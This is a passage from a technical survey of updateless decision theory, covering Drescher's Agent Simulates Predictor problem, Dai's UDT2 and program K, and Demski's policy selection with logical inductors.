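This is Drescher's argument in exact form. The retracing in steps 2 and 3 is the agent's simulation of the predictor, and step 4 is the predictor's general understanding of the agent. Slepnev had published a similar model in 2011. When Slepnev pointed this out, LaVictoire admitted that he had missed the second half of the post he was quoting.

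In the first case, the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search, while in the second, the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the longer search. The agent's loss in the second case therefore can't be attributed to its greater computing power alone, because it also has no proof that the predictor is reliable.

### Is the agent right to take both boxes?

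One commenter used this last point to defend the agent. In the second case, the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms, ZFC, are consistent. If ZFC contained a contradiction, the predictor could "prove" either answer and her forecast would mean nothing. An agent that can't rule this out is arguably right to take both boxes, just as it would be if she had based her forecast on its nationality.

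The same commenter was still uneasy, because the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. If it proved both or neither, one could say that it had no opinion about what one-boxing would lead to. Because it proves only the first, it has a definite opinion, and acting on that opinion costs it $999,000.

A reader of *Example decision theory problem* objected that the predictor has an unfair "epistemic advantage", since she can rely on the agent's axioms but the agent can't rely on hers. The agent's axioms can't be extended to make this trust mutual. If each system proved the other consistent, each could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent. Whoever sets up the problem therefore has to decide which of the two can trust the other.

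A probabilistic agent doesn't need to prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. It could just think that they *probably* are. Someone on the same forum proposed an agent like this, and a critic suggested that it might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms were inconsistent. Two-boxing would then look better than it should, for much the same reason that the $10 looked worthless in the earlier example. The proposer had no proof that this wouldn't happen, and on reflection thought that the agent would behave sensibly only if it didn't trust itself too much, which would be a terrible drawback in an agent that has to plan several decisions ahead.

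Soares and Fallenstein warn more generally that a proof-searching agent finds the best policy only if a proof exists that the policy leads to a good outcome. Such a proof is least likely to exist when others in the environment are searching for proofs about the agent, as in Drescher's problem.

### Deciding before the forecast is known

Several people suggested that the agent should not simulate the predictor. It would decide as usual and take one box, and the predictor, who understands how it thinks, would foresee this. Slepnev agreed that this would win but said that the existing versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". They use whatever they can prove, and they cannot know in advance that they will use only a small part of their computing power. Dai's UDT2, which also chooses when to stop thinking and act, was partly a response to this problem.

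Slepnev explored the idea with a simpler predictor, which runs the agent's program for N steps and, if the program hasn't finished by then, assumes that the agent will take both boxes. He called this the *limited predictor problem*. The agent needs to find its proof within N steps, and for many values of N, an agent that tries proofs one by one is too slow.

For example, suppose N is a number of about a million with no pattern to it, so writing it down takes about 20 bits. N is part of the world program, and any proof about the world program has to quote that program, so the proof is longer than 20 bits. There are more than a million strings of 20 bits, and the agent would have to check them all, using more than N steps, before reaching proofs of the right length. A larger N doesn't help, because the number of strings to check grows along with it.

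If N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of powers of ten, the proof can be short too, and the agent can finish in time. Slepnev designed an agent that reasons about its own running time as well as its output, and in effect chooses both. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I return 'one box' within this many steps, I get $1,000,000", and then returns that output within that many steps. This works because finishing earlier never hurts in the limited predictor problem. Slepnev expected Drescher's problem to be harder.

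Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, suggested how an agent could avoid learning the forecast too soon. If the agent works out within a certain small number of steps that the predictor expects one-boxing, it takes both boxes. Such a discovery would make a reliable predictor wrong, so the agent shouldn't be able to make it in that time. During those steps, the agent can still treat the forecast as depending on its choice. If it proves early on that the forecast will match its choice, it takes one box long before it could have simulated the predictor, and a predictor with little computing power can follow the reasoning. Slepnev first asked whether the predictor wouldn't then expect two-boxing, which Nesov attributed to a confusion about terms. Slepnev thought the approach might one day solve the problem, but he didn't know how to state it in general.

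### Is the problem fair?

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asked whether Drescher's problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, in which only the agent's behaviour may affect the outcome. In Drescher's problem, the outcome also depends on how complicated the agent's algorithm is, because the predictor can foresee the choice of a simple algorithm but may mispredict that of a complicated one.

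Slepnev was inclined to agree that Drescher's problem isn't fair. He had defined three classes of fair problem for UDT, all more or less equivalent. One consists of the single-player game trees described earlier, another of programs that can ask an oracle whether other programs halt, and the third of formulas in provability logic. Drescher's problem doesn't translate into any of them. But Slepnev had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs without oracles, so his classes may be too narrow.

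Dai saw little use in the question. He considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he believed that Drescher had distilled this one from a bargaining problem in which each side writes down a demand (discussed later). Leong thought that doing well in such problems would mean doing badly in others. Dai replied that a theory that does well in both ought to exist, because one could combine two theories, one good at each kind of problem, by first working out which kind one was facing and then applying the right theory.

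Dai's reply shows that there needn't be a trade-off, provided that working out which kind of problem the agent faces is harmless. It might not be harmless in Drescher's problem, because if the combined agent simulates the predictor to classify the problem, it already knows the forecast when it picks a theory.

Soares and Fallenstein called it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. Leong answered that this is "just life when interacting with other agents". In some games, being too clever gives the other players a reason to get rid of you. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has to use all of its power. In the version of the problem that one participant came to prefer, the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and whether to act on what it finds, so if it loses, only its own reasoning is at fault.

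### Does the forecast depend on the choice?

Nesov at first didn't see a problem. He thought the predictor was in effect a rock with "both boxes" written on it, because her answer doesn't depend on the agent's decision. In his view, the agent loses only because the story pairs it with this rock instead of one marked "one box", and taking one box here would only forfeit $1,000.

Drescher accepted that the forecast doesn't depend on the choice in UDT's sense of "depend". He questioned whether that is the right sense for making decisions, and said UDT's own verdict isn't enough to show that it is. Nesov replied that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might be strong enough to settle this case too, and that disputing the verdict doesn't discredit them.

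Thirteen years later, Dai returned to the discussion to reject the comparison with a rock. The predictor forecasts that the agent will take both boxes because she reasons that it follows UDT1.1, will inevitably simulate her, and will then prefer both boxes. The same reasoning would lead her to fill the box for an agent whose theory predictably took one box, whereas a rock would give the same answer to every agent.

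Dai is right about the predictor, but this doesn't quite refute Nesov. An agent whose code is already written can't make the predictor reason about different code. Her forecast depends on which theory the agent follows, and may or may not also depend on what that theory returns on this occasion. UDT treats these two kinds of dependence as the same in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's answer varies with the output of S. Once the agent has simulated her, they are no longer the same. A programmer who is about to write the agent doesn't need to settle whether the forecast depends on the output, and will want to write an agent that takes one box.

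### Repeated play against a slow predictor

In reply to Leong, one participant imagined the same problem repeated over many rounds, with a logical inductor (an algorithm that refines its probabilities as it runs) as the predictor. The inductor has access to the earlier rounds, so if the agent sticks to a policy, the inductor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's source code looks like. Only the policy would then matter, which makes the problem fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

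Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski, who both work on the theory of learning agents, discussed this case. Demski asked what one of Kosoy's learning agents would do in a repeated Newcomb's problem if the predictor was much slower than the agent. He worried that the agent might never settle on a choice. If it usually took one box, it would notice that it could gain by taking both, and if it usually took both, it would notice that one-boxers got more.

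Kosoy answered that it depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and it will settle on one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its behaviour, the agent will settle on two-boxing. Kosoy saw nothing wrong with this. She had once joked about a predictor that consists of a single line, "return DEFECT", with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows the agent will. The joke was half serious. A weak enough predictor just returns a fixed answer that someone has described as a prediction, and Kosoy wasn't convinced that a good theory has to take that description into account.

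Demski agreed that some predictors must be too weak to matter, but he thought that Drescher's could be well above that threshold. He considered an agent that cares little about the future. Taking both boxes now gains $1,000, but if this leaves the opaque box empty in the next round, the agent loses about $1,000,000 then. In that case, taking both boxes is worthwhile only if the agent values money in the next round at less than about a thousandth of its value now. Kosoy said that an agent this impatient should take both boxes, because that is what it prefers.

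Demski thought that impatience didn't explain the result. Suppose the agent and the predictor both have time to think before the first round, and the predictor can forecast even that round correctly. A one-boxing agent then finds a full box in the first round and gets more than a two-boxer, so even an impatient agent would rather have been a one-boxer. The same applies to a last round that is known in advance. The agent has no future payoffs to protect, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees this.

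Kosoy doubted that these assumptions are compatible. An agent with far more computing power than the predictor could calculate the predictor's forecast and do the opposite, so the predictor isn't guaranteed to be right in the first round. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right the first time. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and then it would also learn that one-boxing earns more.

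They came closer when Demski described deciding as something that takes time. An agent might commit itself early, while it is still working out its probabilities, so that a slow predictor can see the commitment. To learn when this is worthwhile, it could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, and notice that an early decision often pays. It might notice too late, in which case taking both boxes is probably the best it can do. (A later section covers a more exact proposal for choosing a policy early with a logical inductor.)

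Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched how her own kind of agent might do it. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate the agent. This works unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to simulate. In that case the predictor might, for instance, assume that the agent will take both boxes. Over many rounds, the agent can learn the simple rule that if it avoids such programs and takes one box, the box will be full.

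The agent might also learn the exact function that turns its state into the predictor's forecast, which amounts to being able to simulate the predictor. In Kosoy's model this does no harm. Kosoy's agent follows whichever hypothesis guarantees it the most money, and it can't tell from the function what state it will be in. By itself, the function guarantees only the $1,000 from taking both boxes, while the simple rule guarantees $1,000,000. The agent therefore settles on one-boxing even though it knows how to work out the forecast. However, it needs many rounds to learn the rule, and Drescher's agent has only one round.

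## UDT2: choosing what program to become and when

Dai came up with UDT2 after noticing that UDT1 and UDT1.1 play the Prisoner's Dilemma badly when one player has much more time to think than the other. The cause is the same as in Drescher's problem, in which the agent simulates its predictor. UDT2 lets the agent choose when to stop thinking and what program to become when it does.

### Unintentional simulation

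Players A and B each cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The amounts below are only an example.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | $3 each | A gets $0, B gets $4 |
| A defects | A gets $4, B gets $0 | $1 each |

Two UDT1 agents with the same code, input and thinking time cooperate here. Both play whatever S returns, so S compares $3 for mutual cooperation with $1 for mutual defection and returns C.

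In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, the players meet once, and both know that agent A has to answer within 10¹⁰⁰ ticks while agent B has 3↑↑↑3. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and the number is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. B reasons as follows:

1. It asks its mathematical intuition module what would follow from returning C and from returning D. The world program runs both agents, so the module has to consider what A does.
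2. A stops within 10¹⁰⁰ ticks. The module can follow A's run to the end, and probably will.
3. A's move is now a known fact, with probability 1 whether B returns C or D. B defects and gains $1.

A can't run B, but it can follow this argument in general terms, so it defects too. Each gets $1 instead of $3. The simulation is unintentional in the sense that B never chooses to run it.

Dai had described the problem in 2009, soon after posting UDT1. Nesov suggested that A's move might depend on B's, so that B's simulation would produce a formula instead of an answer. Dai replied that B could keep simulating until A ran out of time and had to output something. Forbidding simulation wouldn't be a good fix, because in rock-paper-scissors B benefits from simulating its opponent exactly. The trouble is that UDT1 treats the module as a black box, so the agent can't choose how the module works.

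### Programs and thinking time

UDT2 compares programs the agent could become, rather than outputs or policies. A program determines the output for each input, how the agent computes that output, how long the computation takes, and how easily others can predict the result.

UDT2 also treats the time spent deciding as part of the choice. An agent that settles on one box after a minute returns the same output as an agent that takes a year, but a predictor who runs each agent's code for an hour will see only the first agent's answer.

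Dai thought a good theory would need both changes anyway. An agent must be able to choose among programs in order to improve itself, and it must consider its thinking time in order to use its computing power efficiently.

Nesov immediately objected that UDT2 was only UDT1 with a particular set of outputs, each of the form "turn into program T at time t". A commenter on *Functional Side Effects* (2014) recalls the objection, agrees with it, and adds that there should then be a "UDT2.1", which would choose a mapping from inputs to outputs of this form.

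The objection is right that UDT1 can choose a program, since nothing in its formula prevents an output from being an instruction to run other code. It is less convincing about time, because UDT1 compares its outputs only at the end of its computation, and t can't be earlier than that. If B has already worked out A's move by then, A gains nothing from being able to choose t. UDT2 therefore needs some way to stop its computation partway through.

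A later theorem also bears on whether choosing programs adds anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025) studies which agents would keep their properties and not modify themselves. As *Tiling Without Omniscience* restates one of its results, a UDT1 agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. The theorem assumes omniscience, an assumption *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to remove. Dai's agents are far from omniscient, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

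### Interrupting the module

Dai said it was "not entirely clear yet" how to make UDT2 precise, and offered one idea, which assumes a module that continuously runs and refines its probabilities.

1. S receives the input X, and the module starts running.
2. After some time, S interrupts the module. Let t be the moment when this interrupt ends.
3. For every program T, S asks the module what would follow if S, on input X, became T at time t. It uses the answers to calculate an expected utility for each T.
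4. S turns into the program with the highest expected utility and returns T(X), that program's output on the original input.

One of the programs on the list amounts to "let the module run for another period, then ask again". If it scores highest, S goes back to step 2 with better probabilities.

Written like UDT1's formula, the choice at each interrupt is

T* = the T that maximises Σ M_t(X, T, E) × U(E)

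where M_t(X, T, E) is the probability, according to the module at time t, that the world programs would have the histories E if S became T at time t. The subscript t is new. UDT1's M has no date, as though the module had already finished its work.

At each interrupt, S can only act now or put the decision off; it never picks a moment from a list. To score "keep thinking", the module has to forecast what S will turn into once it knows more, and what may happen in the meantime. Suppose the best program now is worth $60, and more thought would probably turn up one worth $80. If waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of missing a deadline and getting nothing, it is worth $72 and S waits. At 50 per cent, it is worth $40 and S acts.

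No agent could carry out step 3 literally, because there are infinitely many programs and an interrupt lasts a finite time. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski uses a similar search over programs and notes that the set of programs may be finite on a finite machine. A computer could then find the best program in principle, though not in practice.

Step 3 also requires the module to work out what would happen if S became a program that it may never become. This requires an account of logical counterfactuals, which UDT1 also needed and neither theory supplies.

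### Program K

Dai began with an intuition about what A and B should do, and then looked for a theory that would make them do it. He thought that A should not settle on C or D directly. It should turn into this program, which he called K:

*Simulate the original agents A and B. Output C if both of them turn into K within the time limit. Otherwise output D.*

K runs A and B until each has turned into another program or a limit of L ticks is reached, and checks whether that program is K. This means K doesn't have to simulate itself, which might never end. A may use L ticks to decide, and K then needs up to L ticks for each of the two simulations, so L has to be less than about a third of A's 10¹⁰⁰ ticks. This works even though B has vastly more time, because K simulates only the first L ticks of B's run.

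If both agents turn into K in time, both cooperate and get $3. If only one does, it defects, so it gets at least $1 and its opponent gets at most $1.

Once A has turned into K, B may still simulate A, but the simulation now ends with a program whose move depends on what B does. If B proves that A becomes K, it can easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K before the limit. B's best choice is therefore to become K at some time t, which earns it $3 rather than at most $1.

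If B has a proof that A becomes K, this step is sound as long as B completes it in time. B has an enormous number of ticks, but K checks only the first L, so B may detect the change too late if A becomes K just before that limit. Dai wanted B to become K whether or not it had simulated A's decision, but his argument covers only the case in which B has a proof.

Dai was more tentative about A, saying only that it "seems plausible" that A would turn into K. Comparing K with simply defecting gives this a little support, assuming B does the same thing either way. If B becomes K, A gets $3 as K and $1 by defecting. If B doesn't, K defects too, so A gets the same amount either way. Turning into K is therefore never worse than defecting and is sometimes better. But A also has to find K better than waiting and better than every other program, and Dai gives no argument that it would.

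### Two copies and one program

UDT2 also deals with the two numbered copies, who win only by picking different letters. UDT1.1 solved this by setting the input aside until it had chosen a policy. Dai noted that UDT2 doesn't need to have this rule built in. Each copy can consider turning into

T = "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B"

Let r be the probability that copy 2 turns into T if copy 1 does. When both turn into T, they get $20 between them, so T is worth at least 20 × r dollars. Dai thought it reasonable to assume that one copy turning into T makes it more likely that the other does. A strong link between the copies didn't help under UDT1, because matching letters earn nothing, but under UDT2 it lets them earn $20, because they can turn into the same program and still return different letters.

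The reverse program, which returns B if the input is 1 and A otherwise, is worth just as much. As under UDT1.1, the copies need to break that tie the same way.

UDT1.1's policies specify both letters, so it needs no estimate of r. UDT2 gives up that advantage but can represent a link that is only partial. *Functional Side Effects* argues that under UDT1.1, copy 1 acts as if it completely controlled copy 2's output, which would be wrong if the copies had different utility functions. A reader replied that UDT1.1 only evaluates what will happen throughout the world if the agent implements a certain mapping, and that calling this control is a matter of language. That reply is fair when both copies want the same thing. If they don't, they may settle on different mappings, and then each needs to know how closely the other's choice follows its own. Dai thought UDT2 might therefore be a better starting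 point for bargaining problems, since it doesn't require the agent to ignore its input.

### A deadline and a million boxes

Dai also thought that UDT2 correctly solves Drescher's problem and two variants of Newcomb's problem that he had devised in April 2010. He offered to give the details if anyone asked, so the UDT2 arguments here for these three problems are reconstructions.

In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor ran an exact simulation of the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ ticks and predicted one-boxing only if the simulation returned "one box" within that time. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ free ticks. Slepnev's limited predictor, which stops after N steps, works similarly.

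Nothing in UDT1 makes it decide quickly. If it thinks for more than 10¹⁰⁰ ticks, the opaque box is empty, and it can get at most $1,000. UDT2 can do better at any interrupt that comes well before the deadline. Its module finds that becoming "return 'one box'" now leads to $1,000,000, becoming "return 'both boxes'" leads to $1,000, and thinking longer risks missing the deadline. S therefore becomes the one-boxing program.

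This is the most secure of the three reconstructions, because the predictor follows an explicit rule and the module needs no assumptions about how she reasons. 10¹⁰⁰ also has a short definition, so a proof about the deadline can be short. S only needs to reach an interrupt after the module has found the argument, while there is still time to act on it.

The variant also shows why choosing a policy is not enough. A program that returns "one box" immediately and one that returns it after 10¹⁵⁰ ticks implement the same policy, but the fast one gets $1,000,000 and the slow one gets nothing. Dai presented the example to Nesov, who wanted to treat the environment as a function of the agent's strategy.

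Drescher's problem has no announced deadline, but UDT2 has to stop before its module works out the forecast. Suppose that at an early interrupt the module gives an 80 per cent chance that the opaque box is full if S now becomes a one-boxer, and 20 per cent if it now becomes a two-boxer. One-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. More thinking is worth only about $1,000 if the module predicts that it would discover the forecast, that S would then take both boxes, and that the predictor would have expected this. S therefore becomes a one-boxer, and the predictor has only a short calculation to follow.

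The source of the 80 and 20 per cent figures is doubtful. To produce them, the module has to model how the predictor reasons before it computes her conclusion, and nothing in the procedure ensures this order. If it has already simulated her, both percentages are the same and S takes both boxes, as UDT1 would. If it has no information about her, it may assign 50 per cent in both cases, and two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead. The predictor also has to foresee that S will stop early.

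In Dai's other variant, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it choose one. He has already predicted the choice, using 10¹⁰⁰ ticks and whatever shortcuts he could find, and has put $1,000,000 in every box except the one he predicted. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ ticks but no copy of Omega's program. If Omega predicts perfectly, the agent gets nothing. If he can only guess, the agent picks the empty box one time in a million and gets $999,999 on average.

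All the boxes look alike to UDT1. If it breaks the tie by taking the first one, Omega will predict that. UDT2 could instead turn into a program that picks a box using the hard-to-guess result of a very long calculation. To be safe, the calculation should take more than 10¹⁰⁰ ticks, which leaves fewer than 10⁵⁰ for deciding to run it. UDT2 again has to decide early, this time so that it can spend longer computing afterwards.

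A long running time isn't enough, because Omega looks for shortcuts. The module would have to be confident that nobody can compute the result faster, which is very hard to prove for a particular calculation. It would also have to find a suitable calculation within its 10⁵⁰ ticks.

The agent should be quick and easy to simulate in the deadline variant, but slow and hard to predict in the million-box variant. Dai concluded that many properties of a decision computation besides its final output can affect the environment. He wasn't sure that UDT1 fails in both variants for the same reason as in Drescher's problem. UDT1 seems to think for too long in both Drescher's problem and the deadline variant, but he allowed that this similarity might be superficial.

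### Which K?

K cooperates only if the other agent turns into exactly the same program. But there is a different K for every time limit, and for each limit there are countless versions that differ only in how they are written. If A chooses a version with a limit of 10²⁰ ticks and B chooses one with 10²¹, the programs don't match, so both defect.

Suppose there are n equally attractive versions and the two agents choose independently. They match with probability 1/n, and each gets 1 + 2/n dollars on average if they defect whenever they don't match. With a thousand versions, that is $1.002, barely more than the $1 each would get without trying. Agents with the same code can share a rule for choosing. An agent like B can see which version A has chosen and copy it, if there is time. Two agents with different code and similar computing power can do neither.

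LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) study a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code, and look for programs that cooperate without being near-copies of each other. With such a program, the exact wording of K would matter less.

Agents that choose what program to become could still conflict over terms. Suppose A becomes a greedier program, K′. If both agents become K′ in time, B always cooperates and A defects at random 60 per cent of the time, so A gets $3.60 on average and B gets $1.20. Otherwise K′ defects. B prefers $1.20 to the $1 from mutual defection, so once it has proved that A has become K′, it should become K′ too.

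This is Dai's argument about B with K′ in place of K. A has a reason to choose K′ if it expects B to give in, which makes it less plausible that A would turn into K. B likewise has a reason to turn early into a program that refuses such terms. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a Center on Long-Term Risk agenda about preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes both a benefit and a risk of credible commitments. AIs that can make them could use a strategy like K, cooperating if and only if the other is committed to the same strategy, but several parties could also lock in incompatible demands.

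### How long to think

In 2011 Dai called UDT2 the most promising approach he knew for fixing some of UDT1's problems. In a November 2016 comment that Timelines Wiki quotes, he still described something like it as the "obvious" next step, but then explained what was wrong with it.

The initial decision process may make a terrible decision if it has too little time, because its probabilities may be very noisy, but with too much time it may learn so many logical facts that it loses out in bargaining with other agents. When several groups are building AIs, each has an incentive to give its own AI's initial process less time than would otherwise be best. The AI can then commit itself before it learns of the others' commitments, in the hope that they will learn of its commitment and respond to it. Dai wanted to avoid this race to commit first but didn't know how.

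In UDT2, an agent that doesn't trust its early beliefs can choose "keep thinking". Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that this helps with noisy beliefs only if they are at least accurate about their own unreliability. Suppose the best program S can find at its first interrupt is worth $10, and more thought would lead it to one worth $50. If the module mistakenly values the first program at $100, S turns into it at once and never reaches a later interrupt that might have corrected the mistake.

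Demski thinks logical induction is the best theory of logical uncertainty so far, but it guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short time. He also finds UDT2 unsatisfying at a more basic level, because thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. Ideally, the early beliefs would already allow for everything that later computations might show, so that a plan made early would respond well to all of it, but he knows of no such beliefs.

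The agent can partly protect itself by becoming a program that keeps thinking. K does this when it simulates A and B, and another program could hold to one early commitment while investigating most questions freely. This helps only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to tell which commitment is worth making.

Demski sees a further difficulty when two such agents meet. Each wants to decide before the other, so it has to decide faster and in a simpler, more predictable way, even though choosing a whole program is much harder than choosing an action. He describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision", which isn't a good way to coordinate.

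### Different uses of the name

Other people discussed the idea publicly years before Dai published his full sketch. Slepnev mentioned UDT2 in September 2013 in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a report on a Machine Intelligence Research Institute meeting. Dai quoted his paragraph about interrupting the module in January 2014, in a comment on *Functional Side Effects*. Because most readers learned of the idea secondhand, people now use the name for several procedures.

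| Whose version | What the agent chooses | How long it thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Dai | A program to turn into | It decides at each interrupt whether to go on |
| Slepnev | The next program to run | Not part of the definition |
| Demski | A policy, written as a program | It decides as it goes |
| Richard Ngo | A policy, judged from an earlier state of knowledge | A small amount of time |

Slepnev summarizes UDT2 as choosing the next program to run instead of the value to return. This helps even without time pressure. Suppose the agent's prior treats the billionth digit of pi as equally likely to be even or odd, and somebody offers a bet that pays $2 if it is even and costs $1 if it is odd. If the agent chooses only between accepting and refusing, accepting is worth $0.50. But the program "calculate the digit, and accept only if it is even" is worth $1. The agent can choose this program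 before it knows the digit and still benefit from the calculation.

Slepnev and Paul Christiano used this idea in a more exact algorithm. Slepnev named it UDT1.5 to avoid raising the major version number for something that might turn out to be wrong. The algorithm assigns a probability to each payoff u that S might get by running program T. It randomly samples valid proofs, with probabilities that depend on their length, from a weighted collection of mathematical theories, some of which may be inconsistent. Among the sampled proofs of statements of the form "if S runs T, the payoff is …", the share that give payoff u is the probability of u.

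Giving shorter proofs more weight is meant to favour sensible statements over spurious ones, since a spurious proof typically has to simulate the whole agent. Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* keeps the search for a program but replaces the prior. Neither version chooses when to stop thinking. Dai's agent doesn't know certain facts because it acts early, while the agents in these two versions judge programs from a prior that leaves those facts open.

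Demski's definition of UDT2 in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* is closer to Dai's. He describes it as UDT1.1, except that the agent chooses a program instead of an input-output mapping and also chooses how long to think. He contrasts this with his own *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which fixes a short thinking time in advance. He doesn't think the difference is large, because an agent with a fixed cutoff can still choose a policy of waiting.

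In Ngo's version, an agent that has reached a state of knowledge Y goes back to some earlier state X, spends a little time finding the policy that looks best from there, and applies that policy to Y. Unlike Dai's agent, which commits itself before it learns the awkward fact, Ngo's may already know the fact and set it aside. The agent must therefore keep its earlier beliefs or be able to reconstruct them. The other players' task is also harder, because they have to know which earlier state the agent will go back to.

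Ngo was suspicious that the agent in this procedure gives up most of its knowledge but keeps its current utility function. He asked how an agent that no longer knows who or where it is could know what it cares about, and suggested that it might also have to go back to its earlier preferences. In reply, someone pointed out that people who discussed UDT2 originally assumed that an agent's preferences never change and are separate from its knowledge, so going back to an earlier state was a way to preserve them.

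## Choosing a policy early with a logical inductor

UDT2 needs an interruptible module that keeps refining its probabilities, but Dai never specified one. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski used a logical inductor. His agent chooses its policy at a fixed early stage instead of UDT2's flexible stopping time, and the policy then uses the agent's later, better beliefs. These changes make the procedure exact enough to work out what it does in particular problems.

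### What a logical inductor guarantees

*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. The inductor posts new prices each day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

Traders can buy and sell at the posted prices. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks losing money only until the prover lists the statement. After that, he makes a guaranteed 50 cents a day. He *exploits* the market, which means that his possible losses are limited but his possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out the trades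 for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices. It requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so between a price at which a trader buys and a price at which the trader sells, there is a price at which the trader does neither. Each day the algorithm merges more traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which this large trader has nothing to gain.

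Several useful properties follow from this one condition:

- **Patterns.** Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. By day n, the inductor learns to give a probability near 1 to the statement that the program's nth output is 0, 1 or 2, even if checking that output would take far longer.
- **Frequencies.** If no efficient method predicts distant digits of pi, the inductor learns to give about 10 per cent to "this digit is a 7" until it has time to calculate the digit.
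- **Stronger axioms.** An inductor that works from Peano arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction from the stronger system ZFC in proofs up to any given length, provided that ZFC is in fact consistent.
- **Self-reference.** Consider the statement "on day n, the inductor will give this statement a probability below 80 per cent". For large n, the inductor's probability on that day approaches 80 per cent, so close that traders can't tell which side it will fall on.

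All of these hold in the long run, and the paper gives no useful limit on how long that is. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about prices on any particular early day, which is a problem for an agent that chooses its policy on such a day.

### Why one stage isn't enough

The simplest way to use a logical inductor is to take the action to which it assigns the highest expected payoff. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can fail when an agent chooses between $5 and $10. Suppose one trader has most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the $10. This bet lowers the expected payoff of the $10 enough that the agent takes the $5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so it lapses, and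 the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

The usual remedy is *exploration*, occasionally taking an action at random. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns that $10 is better. But this teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In one variant, the agent gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and can't foresee when the agent will explore. Exploring therefore changes the agent's action but not the forecast, so taking the $10 always seems to pay more. The agent settles on the $10 and misses the large reward.

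An updateless agent would go back to its prior to choose a policy, but a logical inductor has no such prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried a different kind of inductor, which is uncertain about which theory is true. This fails because such an inductor is in effect certain of the digits of pi. A short program generates all of them, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a much longer description and so gets a far lower probability. An agent with these beliefs could hardly consider what it would want if a distant digit were different.

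In October 2017, Demski's *Predictable Exploration* suggested using the inductor's early prices in place of a prior. The agent would use those prices to choose a policy, and would explore by trying out whole policies. The early inductor can't foresee these experiments, but anyone who has thought for longer can. A predictor who sees that the agent is about to try one-boxing will respond as she would to any other one-boxer, so the agent learns what happens when it one-boxes predictably.

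### The procedure

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turned the suggestion into formulas in December 2017. The agent faces a numbered sequence of problems. In problem n it does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to an early day, f(n), which is much smaller than n.
2. It looks through a list of programs and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff at that day's prices. Now and then it explores by choosing one at random.
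3. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the prices to the chosen program, and takes whatever action the program returns.

Demski's example is f(n) = log(n). With logarithms to base 2, the agent would choose its policy for problem 1,000,000 on about day 20.

Leaving exploration aside, and writing m for the early day f(n), the rule is

p* = the p that maximises E_m(U, if the agent's policy is p)

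action = p*(P_n)

where E_m is the expected payoff at the prices on day m, and P_n is the full set of prices on day n. The "if" is an ordinary conditional probability. In Demski's full formula, the expectation is about an unspecified problem x for which f(x) = m. By day m there may be no meaningful prices for statements that mention n, because n is such a large number. The chosen program can look at the true n later.

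One program on the list might be "take one box whatever the prices are". Another is "take the action with the highest expected payoff on day n", which postpones the decision.

The list grows with n so that it eventually includes the best program, but it has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, the inductor would have poor estimates for most of the programs, and the program with the highest estimate would probably be overrated. With a slowly growing list, a trader has time to find the top few programs and bet against them all, which lowers their prices. Demski assumes that traders have exponential time, more than the original definition allows. This assumption is not very restrictive because, according to *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an ordinary inductor becomes one of this kind if we keep only a sparse subset of its days.

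The agent learns from earlier problems, but in each problem it cares only about that problem's payoff. It never gives up money in one problem to be treated better in the next, so it isn't playing a repeated game in the usual sense.

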